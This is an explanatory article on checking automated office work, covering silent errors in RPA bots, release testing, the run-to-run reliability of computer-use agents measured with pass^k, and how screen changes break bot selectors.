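# Checking automated office work: verification and reconciliation lessons from robotic process automation

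## What bots did in the back office and how their work went wrong

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that does rule-based office tasks by operating the same screens a clerk would use. A bot is a single running RPA script, not a physical robot. It logs in with its own user name, opens a form, fills in the fields, clicks Save and goes on to the next case. It follows fixed steps, with no language model choosing them. Telephone companies, insurers and banks adopted RPA in the 2010s, mostly for the back office, the departments that process orders, claims and payments out of the customer's sight.

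Much back-office work is copying. A literature review, *Robotic Process Automation* (2020), found that most of the processes firms automated were "swivel-chair" processes: a person takes an input from one place, such as an email, applies some rules to it and enters the result in a system of record, the one whose data the organisation treats as authoritative. Once a bot does the copying, nobody watches the form being filled in, so firms built tests, exception queues, record comparisons and human review to check whether each record was right. The same problem arises with language models that can operate a computer.

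### Why firms drove the screen

Two systems can exchange data directly through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program pass data to another without using a screen. But many older systems have no API, and building one takes programmers. *Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, 2018) describes RPA as working "outside-in", meaning that the bot sits on top of the existing systems and leaves them unchanged. The paper ranks office work by how often each type of case occurs. The most common types justify a proper integration project, and the rarest need a person's judgment. The paper places RPA between them, for work that is repetitive but too infrequent to justify an integration project, such as entering each new university employee in a dozen disconnected databases.

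*Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes a trial in which Telefónica O2, then the second-largest mobile operator in the United Kingdom, automated SIM swaps both with bots and with its existing process-management software. In a SIM swap, a customer gets a new SIM card and keeps the old number. In 2010, consultants from the RPA vendor Blue Prism took two weeks to configure a bot for SIM swaps and one other task. An internal team took three weeks to automate SIM swaps and a similar second task with the existing software, so the technical effort hardly differed. However, the company projected that automating ten processes would pay for itself in 10 months with bots, against up to three years with the process-management software. Part of the gap probably comes from how the company counted costs. Process-management projects needed IT developers,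 while the back-office manager could staff the bot projects by reassigning existing employees, at no apparent cost to the budget.

By April 2015 the company had over 160 "robots" (each a Blue Prism licence), which processed between 400,000 and 500,000 transactions a month. They covered 15 core processes and about 35 percent of all back-office transactions. Blue Prism was the launch sponsor of the research, and the study openly aims to persuade other firms of the technology's value. There is no particular reason to doubt the volumes, but the study reports only returns, turnaround times and customer calls avoided, not how many records the bots got wrong.

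Working through the screen caused problems that do not show up in a payback period. An API normally returns an explicit answer, such as a record number or an error code. A bot at the screen gets whatever appears next, so the developer has to decide in advance what counts as success. Oversight also suffered. Eulerich, Gruene and Wood (2024), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation*, a guide for auditors and managers, warn that staff outside IT can set up bots so easily that the bots often run outside the usual IT controls. The American Accounting Association's *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, which summarises interviews with professionals, adds that firms often use a bot as a "Band-Aid" over a fault in the underlying system, which leaves the fault in place.

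### One invoice, from the email to the ledger

In this invented example, a company's bot enters 1,000 supplier invoices a day into an accounting system. Each invoice arrives as an email attachment. A person or a text-recognition program turns it into named fields for supplier, invoice number, date, amount and order number. These fields make up a work item, one unit of work with its own status. The item joins the work queue, the list where bots pick up jobs and report results.

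The scheduler starts the bot at a set hour. The bot then follows a script, a list of steps that a developer has written and tested: log in, take the next item, open the new-invoice form, fill it in, save. It finds the box for the amount with a selector, a stored description of the box that might include its name and the window it belongs to. Older screen-scraping tools recorded exact mouse movements and replayed them, so they missed a box that had shifted slightly. RPA tools avoid this, as *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) explains, because they identify the element itself and don't rely on its coordinates. A selector can still fail if the screen is redesigned.

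The script also contains the rules a clerk would apply, such as checking that the supplier exists in the system and that the order number belongs to an open order. If both checks pass, the bot clicks Save, waits for the confirmation screen and sets the item's status to "complete". It logs each action as it goes.

Commercial products divide these parts between separate programs. In the RPA product UiPath, developers build the script in Studio, a program named Robot runs it, and Orchestrator handles schedules, queues and reports (*Optimizing Structured Data Processing through Robotic Process Automation*, 2024). A simple recorder on a clerk's desktop has no such supporting programs. In their teaching case *Robotic process automation* (2017), Willcocks, Lacity and Craig call such tools "fire and forget" because they replay keystrokes with no information about how far the process has got.

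At the end, the invoice has a status in the work queue and a record in the accounting system. The status is only the bot's report about the record, so the two may not match.

*Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015), a study with the same launch sponsor, describes a real bot doing much the same job at a company that processed paperwork for the London insurance market. Brokers sent in premiums as unstructured files, and staff put the data into a standard template. At a scheduled time, the bot read each request, ran the checks a person used to run, created the premium advice note and left the cases that failed the checks to people. The bot processed a batch of 500 notes in around 30 minutes, a job that had previously taken days.

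### How the work went wrong

On the first pass through its 1,000 invoices, the invented bot completes 940. On 20 others the run stops partway: the accounting program freezes, say, or the connection drops. This is an application exception, a technical failure after which a retry may succeed, and here 15 of the 20 go through on retry. The remaining 40 the bot refuses for good reason. The supplier does not exist, or the order number is missing. Such a case is a business exception: the data or the rules forbid completion, so retrying is pointless and a person has to sort it out. The work queue then shows this:

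| Result in the work queue | Invoices |
|---|---|
| Complete on the first pass | 940 |
| Complete after a retry | 15 |
| Sent to people as business exceptions | 40 |
| Sent to people after a failed retry | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 |

These proportions are realistic for an established bot. At Xchanging, first-time completion had reached 93 percent by May 2015. The manager in charge told Willcocks and colleagues that people handled about 7 percent of the automated work, mainly business exceptions, and that technical failures were very rare. New bots can do far worse. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (Průcha, 2023) examines ten troubled bots, most of them in banks, that had recently gone live and had success rates from 19 to 99 percent.

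The figures in the table measure how much work the bots finished, not whether it was correct. In 3 of the 15 successful retries, the first attempt had saved the invoice before failing, so the retry saved it again. One invoice marked complete never reached the ledger. The accounting system therefore holds 957 new records, while the queue lists 955 completed invoices. Two of the saved amounts are also wrong, one $900 too high and the other $900 too low, so the errors cancel out in the day's total.

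Each of these six is a silent error, meaning a wrong, missing or duplicate record that triggered no alert. A frozen program leaves an unfinished item and a refused invoice goes to a person, but a silent error is among the 955 items marked complete, which nobody has a reason to open. The supplier may notice first, when a payment arrives twice or not at all.

When Telefónica O2 opened preorders for the iPhone, some excited customers ordered several times, and the bot shipped them several phones. A clerk would probably have guessed that each customer wanted only one. As far as Lacity and colleagues report, the bot fulfilled every order because it had no rule about repeated ones, and nothing malfunctioned. The head of the back office said afterwards that the company had to add "common sense" rules that nobody had needed while people did the work.

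Even a complete log would have been little help in catching these errors, because it shows only what the bot did. Early adopters told the same researchers that bots carried minimal compliance risk because the software logged every action and auditors could inspect the log. In the iPhone case, however, the log would presumably have shown a series of correctly processed orders, and in the invoice example it would show a click on Save for the invoice that the accounting system never stored. To catch either error, someone has to compare the log with something else, such as the ledger, the original invoice or the customer's likely intention.

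Some firms instead dropped checks after automating. Telefónica O2 used to check that staff had lifted the bar on a customer's account after a SIM swap. Once it automated that step, it dropped the check as pointless. It also stopped verifying that orders had gone out, because the order process was 99.99 percent accurate. That may have been a sensible saving, since checking hundreds of thousands of orders to find a handful of faults is expensive. But the decision relied on a measured error rate, and a company that stops checking no longer measures that rate. Automation removes typing slips and forgotten steps, but it doesn't fix a missing rule or a save that fails without a message.

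Speed makes this worse, because a bot with a faulty rule repeats the fault as quickly as it works. During the 2010 trial, the bot completed so many transactions so quickly that Telefónica O2's fraud and security team went looking for an intruder. Van der Aalst and colleagues warned that a bot may go on imitating people after circumstances have changed, and that its wrong decisions "may remain unnoticed for some time", with disastrous results. At 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, one unnoticed error in every thousand would produce 400 to 500 bad records.

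### Agents that choose their own steps

A computer-use agent is a language model that reads a screen and chooses its own clicks and keystrokes to complete a task given in words. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, documentation for developers who build on the company's model Claude, lists 17 tools the model can call, including ones for taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and zooming in. The model requests an action, the developer's program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. *Computer use*, an earlier version of the documentation, calls this cycle the "agent loop". The loop ends when the model replies with text and requests no further action.

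A developer fixes a bot's steps before the run, while an agent chooses its steps during the run. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2027) use this difference to place the technologies on a scale, with RPA at the end where developers decide nearly everything in advance.

*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) describes a small test in which a UiPath bot and an agent each watched a fictional share price on a web page. The agent's instructions were five short lines: open the browser, go to the address, click Select, pick the company, and report when the price drops below 70. They didn't specify where the menu was on the page or how it opened, so the model had to work that out from the screen on every run. The bot's developer had to program the handling of the same menu beforehand, and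 spent about ten minutes repairing it before the first successful run.

A fixed script and an agent can follow the same overall order of work. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, gave both the same nine-step job of fetching breast-imaging reports from a laboratory's web portal: read the list of patients, put them in a queue, log in, search for a name, select the right examinations, download the reports, record the download, repeat for the next patient, and update the status. The agent had to work out for itself how to carry out the steps on the screen.

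In practice firms mix the two. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established RPA platforms now let a workflow call a language-model agent for one step, such as drafting a reply to a customer or passing a message to the right employee. Most of the company deployments that Ali and colleagues observed were fixed workflows that called an agent at certain points.

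At the invented company, an agent would differ from the bot in the steps it takes between opening the accounting system and clicking Save. A reviewer can read the bot's script before the first invoice arrives and see every field it will fill and every button it will press. An agent told to "enter this invoice" might look up one supplier by name and the next by number, and both records might be correct. A reviewer can see the full list of the agent's steps only after the run.

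## Testing before release, and whether the same task gives the same result twice

A developer sets a bot's steps in advance, so a company can test them before the bot works on a real ledger. Organisations that ran bots borrowed their testing procedure from ordinary software releases.

### How a bot gets into production

The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), a guide for US government agencies, describes the steps in some detail. For the invoice bot, they would be roughly as follows.

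Someone first writes a process design document that describes what the bot does at each step, which systems it touches, and how the company will run and maintain it. A developer builds the script in a separate development environment, then runs it on test cases with a tester. Eulerich and colleagues ask for cases that cover the different paths through the process, and for a test at full volume. For invoices, that means testing at least a normal invoice, one from an unknown supplier and one with a missing order number, and then a full day's volume of a thousand invoices.

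Next, the process owner checks the results and signs them off. In the federal guide, this is the person who used to do the task by hand, which seems a good choice. The repeated iPhone orders at Telefónica O2 would have passed any test that a developer derived from the written rules, but a former clerk might have asked about customers who order twice. After the sign-off, an administrator with no access to the development environment moves the script into production. Nobody may make ad hoc changes there, so the script stays as it was when it passed testing.

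The guide recommends that different people develop, test and operate a bot, because RPA tools are simple enough for one person to do all three within days. Accounting departments apply the same principle to payments, where it is called maker-checker. One person enters a transaction and a different person approves it.

Each live bot also needs a named owner. Eulerich and colleagues recommend keeping an inventory of all bots that run without supervision, with each bot's purpose, location, version and responsible people, and regularly comparing it with the bots actually running. Any later change starts with a written request that gives the reason, expected effect and risks, and the changed bot must be tested and approved again. Bots also need new testing and approval when the accounting system is updated. The Federal RPA Community of Practice advises RPA teams to find out about updates beforehand,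 so that they can adapt and retest the bot and release it together with the update.

Eulerich and colleagues wrote their guide for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five accounting and auditing associations. COSO's general internal control framework has 17 principles under five components, which range from the culture that management sets to the monitoring of the controls. The guide lists 14 requirements for bots in four areas (the decision to use a bot, access to its code, changes to it, and daily IT operations) and assigns each one to a component. Auditors who use the COSO framework can therefore examine bots under the same headings as everything else. The requirements come from interviews with auditors and IT specialists and from practitioners' feedback, so they reflect professional opinion about what works. Comparing error rates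 from bots with and without the controls would provide stronger evidence.

For *RPA in Accounting Risk and Internal Control* (2024), Kogan, Kokina and colleagues interviewed 20 managers of RPA programmes in accounting. Some organisations ran all their bots from one central office, others left control entirely to the departments, and the rest fell in between. The managers also described risk assessments specific to RPA and specialised monitoring of whether the bots performed as expected.

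The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, founded the Federal RPA Community of Practice and had 119 active bots of its own by December 2022. Its policy required automatic monitoring of what each bot read and wrote, a weekly review of the logs, and an annual review of every bot. None of this happened, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024). The programme never built the monitoring, and the people assigned to review the logs never got access to them. Staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic.

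The agency then changed the policy to match its practice. GSA's *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023) dropped all three requirements but kept the checks before release, in which a process owner approves the design document and a security officer or manager approves the bot before it may run. The audit covered compliance with security rules, so it is unknown how many wrong records the missing reviews would have caught.

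### What a passed test is worth

GSA's choice makes some sense if a tested bot keeps doing what it did in the test. The policy describes RPA as yielding "predictable results", and the Federal RPA Community of Practice writes that bots "should, by their nature, seldom break". Given the same invoice and the same screen, a script presses the same buttons on Friday as it did on Monday. One successful test of an ordinary invoice therefore covers thousands of similar ones, and the main reason to test again is a change in the script or its environment. Eulerich and colleagues also recommend regular functional tests of important bots, but most of their procedure applies when something changes.

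A bot repeats the same steps on every run, but the results can differ. In the invoice example, 15 failed runs succeed on retry with the same script because the accounting program is in a different state by then.

An agent can take different steps on the same task even when its written instructions, model version, tools and settings are all frozen. GSA allows artificial intelligence in bots only by exception, with extra approval from the RPA security manager and the agency's chief information security officer. GSA's policy includes no separate test for these bots.

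### Two trials of bots against agents

Průcha and colleagues gave three practice tasks to a UiPath bot and to Anthropic's computer-use agent. One was the share-price watch. Another was to copy employee records from a spreadsheet into a web form that rearranged its fields after each round. The third was to read four invoices, partly from images, and write their details to a file.

| Task | Bot: successful runs | Agent: successful runs | Bot: average time | Agent: average time | Bot: development | Agent: development |
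|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet to form | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 140 s | – | 40 min | – |
| Share price | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 54 s | 110 s | 38 min | 10 min |
| Four invoices | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20 s | 203 s | 240 min | 15 min |

The agent's only attempt at the form ended when the application froze, so it hardly measures the model's performance. On the invoices, the bot succeeded in ten runs out of ten and the agent in six, but Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.087, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if both really had the same success rate. One more failed run by the agent would have lowered it to about 0.03. Ten runs each are too few to tell whether the agent was as reliable as the bot, so the lack of statistical significance does not show that it was.

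Ten runs is a small sample for the bot too, since a program that fails one time in ten still has a 35 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The bot's ten successes are convincing because anyone can read its script and see that an eleventh run would follow the same steps. For the agent, the runs are nearly all the evidence. In the invoice task, it sometimes opened LibreOffice, an office suite it did not need, and those runs usually failed. The instructions were the same as in the successful runs.

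The agent took far less time to develop than the bot. The invoice bot took four hours, and about two of those seem to have gone on learning text recognition and correcting a formatting mistake, but the other two are still far more than the agent's 15 minutes. Each time was measured only once, with one developer. The study is also early. It used Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, through a tool in public beta, so its success rates are a poor guide to agents in late 2026.

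Schulz and colleagues tested a bot and an agent on real records, the breast-imaging reports of 69 patients of a Brazilian specialist. Each program went through the same patients twice, a week apart, in the same daily batches. Four patients turned out not to be registered at the laboratory. For every examination on a patient's list, the program had to decide whether to download the report. It was supposed to download reports of mammograms and breast ultrasounds from 2024 and 2025, once each, and skip everything else, including pre-operative letters with very similar names.

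The study gives the counts for both rounds combined, but the agent's split by round can be worked out from its recall in each round and the changes in its other scores.

| Decision | Bot, both rounds | Agent, both rounds | Agent, first round | Agent, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded a wanted report | 142 | 137 | 66 | 71 |
| Missed a wanted report | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Downloaded an unwanted document | 5 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
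| Left an unwanted document alone | 309 | 303 | 150 | 153 |

The bot made 5 wrong decisions out of 456 and the agent made 16, for accuracies of 98.90 and 96.49 percent. The baseline for accuracy is high, since a program that downloaded nothing would have scored 69 percent. The error counts also understate the problems in the raw downloads, because both programs fetched duplicate reports and a later step merged any two documents whose text was at least 90 percent similar.

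The agent took 207 seconds per patient, compared with 16 for the bot, and cost $0.187 per report, compared with $0.030. If processing an invoice took as long as processing a patient, one bot would finish the daily 1,000 invoices in under five hours, while one agent would need more than two days.

The results of each round matter more to a release decision than the totals. The agent's recall, the share of wanted reports it fetched, was 92.96 percent in the first round and 100 percent in the second. A company that tested it only in the second week would have seen every report arrive and might well have approved it, though the same test a week earlier would have shown five reports missing. Schulz and colleagues could not explain the difference and left it for later work.

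The bot was not perfectly repeatable either. Judging by its scores, it made two unwanted downloads in one round and three in the other. This happened because, according to the logs, the script sometimes picked the wrong part of the page or read a part that was still loading. The developers corrected that code and did not see the fault again in later tests, which is how release control should work. They could not do the same for the agent's missing reports, because there was no faulty line of code to correct.

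Schulz and colleagues report a complete-download rate of 100 percent for both the bot and the agent, defined as the share of registered patients for whom the program collected every expected report. But five reports were missing from the agent's first round, so at least one patient's set was incomplete and the agent's rate cannot have been 100 percent. Perhaps the researchers counted patients for whom the agent finished the procedure, as a work queue counts invoices marked complete. Either way, the figure cannot support the paper's conclusion that the bot and the agent differ in cost and speed but not in reliability.

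The hybrid design also limited what the agent decided. The model navigated the portal, listed the examinations to fetch and opened each report. Fixed code, shared with the bot, filtered examinations by date and keyword and kept a history to prevent repeat downloads. Once a report was open, the model had to call a fixed function that checked the text for signs of a pre-operative letter and saved the file. The model was instructed not to extract the report itself. At the end, it had to return its results in a set format, which other code validated.

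This division of labour is probably sensible, since the model handles the part that is hard to script and the rules stay in code that a tester can check once. The 96.49 percent score therefore measures the model and the code together. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the agent's unwanted downloads came from the model's interpretation of the reports, but in their design the fixed function checked the text, so the errors may have arisen earlier, when the model made its list.

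The design also switched automatically to a second model whenever the first was unavailable or over its usage limit. A release manager would dislike this, because the same switch in a bot would be an unapproved change of version.

The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might have done better. The portal's layout did not change between rounds, so the study could not test whether the agent would have handled a new layout better than the bot.

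### Running the same task many times

Two rounds are enough to show that an agent's results vary, but not by how much. To measure the variation, researchers run each task many times and report two measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks the agent completes at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it completes in all k. Pass^k is closer to what an accounts department needs, because a supplier's monthly invoice has to be entered correctly every month.

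To estimate pass^k for one task, researchers run it n times and count the successes. They divide the number of ways to pick k runs from the successes by the number of ways to pick k runs from all n. With four successes in five runs, pass^2 is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. An agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78 percent of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36 percent all ten times, so on roughly four tasks in ten it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

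One obvious possible cause of inconsistent results is the randomness with which a language model picks its next word. Developers can usually remove it by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the likeliest word. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried this with three open models. The share of tasks completed three times out of three rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for Qwen. For all three models, it stayed well below the success rate for a single run. Making the model reuse one fixed plan did not solve the problem either. Presumably the screen differs a little from run to run, for instance in how quickly a window loads, and a small difference early on can change what the agent does afterwards.

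Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5's three-out-of-three score rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 61.2 to 67.3 percent. So part of the unreliability came from vague requests, which the agent read in different reasonable ways on different runs. When a simulated user explained after a failure what was wrong and let the agent try again, GPT-5 reached 63.2 percent, compared with 55.7 percent when it learned only that it had failed.

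A company could not copy this experiment exactly, because the researchers took the missing details from the benchmark's grading program. But a good process design document should contain much the same information, which is a reason to keep writing one even for an agent that could in principle work from a one-sentence instruction.

The researchers had a model extract a plan from past attempts, gave the plan to the agent, and refined it once. GPT-5's score rose from 57.6 to 65.1 percent, but Claude's fell from 67.3 to 66.2 percent.

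The newest results look much better. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, on 50 OSWorld tasks. The agent completed 42 tasks all five times, two tasks four times and six tasks never. It therefore succeeded every time on 84 percent of the tasks, and its average success rate for a single run was 87.2 percent. The comparison with GPT-5 is loose, because those figures come from a different agent program and ten attempts, but the improvement is too large for these differences alone to explain. Most of the remaining failures are on the six tasks that this agent cannot do.

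An agent's average pass rate can stay steady even when its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini worked from screen images alone and passed 52.5 percent of 278 tasks in each of two runs. Yet 48 tasks (17.3 percent) changed outcome between the runs. 24 went from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass, so the changes cancelled out, as the two $900 errors do in the invoice example. Gemini 3 Flash, which had browser tools, passed 95.1 percent, and only 2.5 percent of its tasks changed outcome.

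Agents can also fail the same task repeatedly. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. In the "divert" category, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent got 11 percent of the tasks right all three times. The failures recurred across attempts, so rerunning a task helped little.

### The odds of k successes in a row

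Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of k successes in a row is then p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k. It falls faster than most people expect:

| Success rate p | 10 in a row | 100 in a row | 1,000 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
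| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

By this calculation, an agent that enters 99.9 percent of invoices correctly would still make at least one mistake on most days at the invented company.

The formula assumes that every task has the same success rate and that attempts are independent, and in practice both assumptions often fail. GPT-6 Astra's average of 87.2 percent would imply a 50 percent chance of five successes in a row, but it achieved 84 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average of 70.2 percent would imply 35 percent for three in a row, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured 61.2 percent. The averages mix tasks that the agent nearly always completes with tasks that it nearly always fails, and repeating an easy task adds little risk. The right method is to calculate p^k for each task and then average the results. If attempts at each task are independent, this figure is never lower than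 the one the formula gives for the overall average, and it is usually higher.

For a batch of different invoices, each entered once, the formula can instead overstate the chance that all of them succeed. The true chance is the product of their separate probabilities, which is never higher than the formula's answer. For example, an agent that always enters the same 990 of the 1,000 invoices correctly and always gets the other 10 wrong has an average success rate of 99 percent but no chance of a day without mistakes.

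Attempts can also fail together for a shared reason, such as a slow server or a new model version that misreads one supplier's layout. When this happens, there are more days without failures than the formula predicts, but some days have far more failures.

When a company is deciding whether to release an agent, consistent failures are easier to handle than occasional ones. If the agent always fails on a certain type of invoice, the first test will show it, and the company can leave those invoices to a person. If it fails only one time in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem.

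Two recent proposals make repeated runs part of the release test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the first run, and adding extra runs where results vary or mistakes would have serious consequences. It scores measures such as task success and compliance with rules separately, so a good score on one cannot offset a bad score on another.

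*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes running each task five times and checking whether the results stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail). It excludes runs that fail for reasons outside the agent, such as exhausted credit or a dead test machine. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing agents, but an accounts department would want to know about those runs too, because a supplier goes unpaid whatever caused the failure.

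Five runs are likely to catch only the more frequent failures. An agent that fails one time in ten has a 59 percent chance of passing all five. For each type of invoice, testers would need 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, or 299 runs if the agent fails one time in a hundred.

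## What happens when the screen changes

A bot that passes a test has been checked only against the screen as it looked that day. The maker of the accounting software may later add a field, reword a label or redesign a page, while the bot's script stays the same. Whether the bot can still process invoices then depends mostly on how it finds each box on the form.

### How a bot finds a field

*Investigating the robustness of locators in template-based Web application testing* (De Luca, Fasolino and Tramontana, 2024) sorts the tools that record and replay work on web pages by whether they store a box's coordinates, its appearance, or its place in the page's code. A coordinate tool might store a point 400 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 310 from the top, and click there. An image tool might store a picture of the word "Amount", search the screen for it and click a fixed distance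 to its right.

Most selectors use the page's code, which is a tree of nested elements. A page might contain a form, for example, with rows that each contain a label and a box. A selector can identify a box by its path through the tree, such as "the fourth box in the form", by an attribute, such as an id the page's developer gave it, or by the label beside it. Desktop programs often expose a similar tree of windows and controls.

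The invented company's form has five boxes, from top to bottom: Supplier, Invoice number, Date, Amount and Order number. The page's code gives the amount box the id "amount", which clerks never see. The table shows what happens when the bot tries to enter an amount after each of four separate changes.

| How the bot finds the box | Label changes from "Amount" to "Total" | Internal id changes | Amount and Order number swap places | New Discount box appears above Amount |
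|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen position | Works | Works | Wrong box | Wrong box |
| Image of the label | Stops | Works | Works | Works |
| Path that counts boxes | Works | Works | Wrong box | Wrong box |
| Internal id | Works | Stops | Works | Works |
| Nearby label | Stops | Works | Works | Works |

If one update rewords the label, moves the box and adds the new one, only the id still identifies the right box. But moving fields don't always break a script. The bot that Průcha and colleagues tested still worked on a form whose fields kept changing position.

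A missing id or label stops the bot, and someone finds out. Coordinates and counted paths are more dangerous because there is nearly always some box at the stored position, so the bot can keep typing into the wrong one. Suppose the bot finds every box by counting, and the update adds the Discount box just before Amount. For an invoice of $1,200 on order 45017, the bot types 1200 into Discount and 45017 into Amount. If the form accepts an empty order number, the ledger records an invoice for $45,017 and the work queue lists it as complete.

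A bot that finds boxes by their labels can also pick the wrong one. If the new box is labelled "Amount before tax", a selector that looks for the word "Amount" matches two boxes. Selenium, a widely used open-source tool for controlling a browser from a script, then takes the first match in the page's code, according to *Who's to Blame?*, a study of broken web tests (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025). A careful developer makes the bot stop unless exactly one box matches.

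The master's thesis *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Hammoudi, 2016) describes a similar case with a car registration form. The script finds the "Male" option by its position among the form's elements. When the developer removes the name box, the positions shift, so the script selects "Female" and continues. It fails only a few steps later, when an expected warning does not appear. A script without such a check would have submitted the form.

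### How often scripts break

Researchers have counted breakages in automated web tests, which are scripts that click through a site to check that it still works. *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* (Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues, 2021) groups these tests with RPA. Both depend on the page's code and break mainly because a locator (the testers' word for a selector) no longer finds its element.

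Hammoudi recorded tests for the first version of each of eight open-source web applications, then ran them on each later version, repairing whatever broke before moving to the next. She found 1,065 breakages over 453 versions. The conference paper by Hammoudi, Rothermel and Tonella (2016) reports the same totals.

| Cause of the breakage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute of the element, such as its id | 474 | 44.5% |
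| Visible text of the element | 63 | 5.9% |
| Path through the page's tree | 131 | 12.3% |
| Position in a count of similar elements | 116 | 10.9% |
| Values, such as a new required field or a deleted menu option | 162 | 15.2% |
| Page reloads, session time limits and pop-ups | 119 | 11.2% |

The first four rows are all selector failures and make up 73.6 percent of the total. Each new version caused about 2.4 breakages on average, in suites that ended with 36 to 57 tests, so a typical update left most tests working.

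These totals are consistent, but the thesis has an error in its breakdown of the 474 attribute failures. It lists 56 caused by ids that the application generates automatically, whereas the counts for the eight applications add up to 86, which makes these ids the most common attribute problem. They can change whenever the application creates a new record, so a bot's developer should avoid them even when they look unique.

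Ids may lead the table simply because most of the selectors used them. Colyer (2016) points out in a blog post about the conference paper that nobody knows how often the tests used each type of selector, so we can't conclude from the table that ids are the worst thing to rely on.

De Luca and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every type of selector the same work. They recorded one test on each of two web applications, in seven versions with different selectors, and then made 192 changes to the pages, one at a time. Fifteen changes removed something the test needed. That left 177 that a good selector should survive, with these results for five of the seven types:

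| What the selector uses | Failures in 177 changes |
|---|---|
| Full path from the top of the page | 72 (41%) |
| Mostly text and neighbouring elements (the Katalon Recorder tool's first suggestion) | 44 (25%) |
| Style names | 34 (19%) |
| Attributes such as the id, where available | 24 (14%) |
| A unique marker that the researchers added to every element beforehand | 10 (6%) |

Attributes did better than paths, text or styles. The percentages are useful for comparing selectors, but they do not predict how often a bot will break, because the researchers chose the changes and applied many of them to the elements the tests used. They also invented the marker method, which ranked first.

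Zhang and colleagues tested scripts on 120 popular commercial websites. For each site, they scripted the longest task that people had recorded there in mid-2023, such as booking a trip or requesting a quote. When they ran the scripts on the live sites in late 2024, all 120 failed. They repaired each script until it passed at least twice, then ran them all again about six months later. By then, 98 of the 120 (81.7 percent) had broken again.

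Of the 98 scripts, 50 failed because of an "incidental update", a small change to the page that was a side effect of unrelated development work. Another 24 failed because of a poorly chosen selector, 12 because the site had changed the steps of the task, and 5 because their test data was out of date. The remaining 7 failed for other reasons, such as acting before the page was ready.

A company's bots will probably fail at a lower rate than four in five every six months. That figure counts a script as failed if any one step breaks, so longer scripts are more likely to fail. If each step independently has a 90 percent chance of surviving six months, a script with 15 steps has only a 21 percent chance. Choosing the longest task on each site therefore raised the failure rate. Shopping and travel sites also probably change more often than most accounting systems. The causes of failure probably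 apply to office bots more than the rate does, except for outdated test data, because a bot that takes its dates from a work item has no old date in its script.

### Defences and their costs

Better selectors are the easiest defence. In an article by The Enterprisers Project, a website for IT managers, Stephan Blasilli of a renewable energy company advises having the bot search for a field's label, or use keyboard shortcuts, so that it doesn't rely on the layout. According to the same article, the label may change in the next release.

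The scripts in the Waterloo study already used ids rather than positions where possible, and waited for each element to appear before using it. They still broke, because the incidental updates often changed or removed ids, and sometimes even attributes that developers add for testing.

Markers like those of De Luca and colleagues hold up better, and a program added 234 of them to one application in 9 milliseconds. But adding them requires the application's source code, which a company that buys its accounting system rarely has. The company can at least check whether the form's boxes have stable ids before it pays for a bot. Zhang and colleagues recommend such an audit before any large automation project.

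The Federal RPA Community of Practice recommends getting advance notice of software updates, which takes little beyond someone's attention. However, this works best for changes that the software maker thinks are worth announcing. A developer who changes an id as a side effect of other work may not know that anyone depends on it. Incidental changes of this kind caused half of the repeat failures in the Waterloo study.

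A scheduled trial run can catch unannounced changes. An hour before the day's work, the bot opens the invoice form, looks for each box, compares the label beside it with a stored copy, and closes the form without saving. The run takes a few minutes and requires someone on call early in the morning. It cannot test the Save button unless the company keeps a dummy supplier and deletes that supplier's invoices afterwards, and it will miss any update made later in the day.

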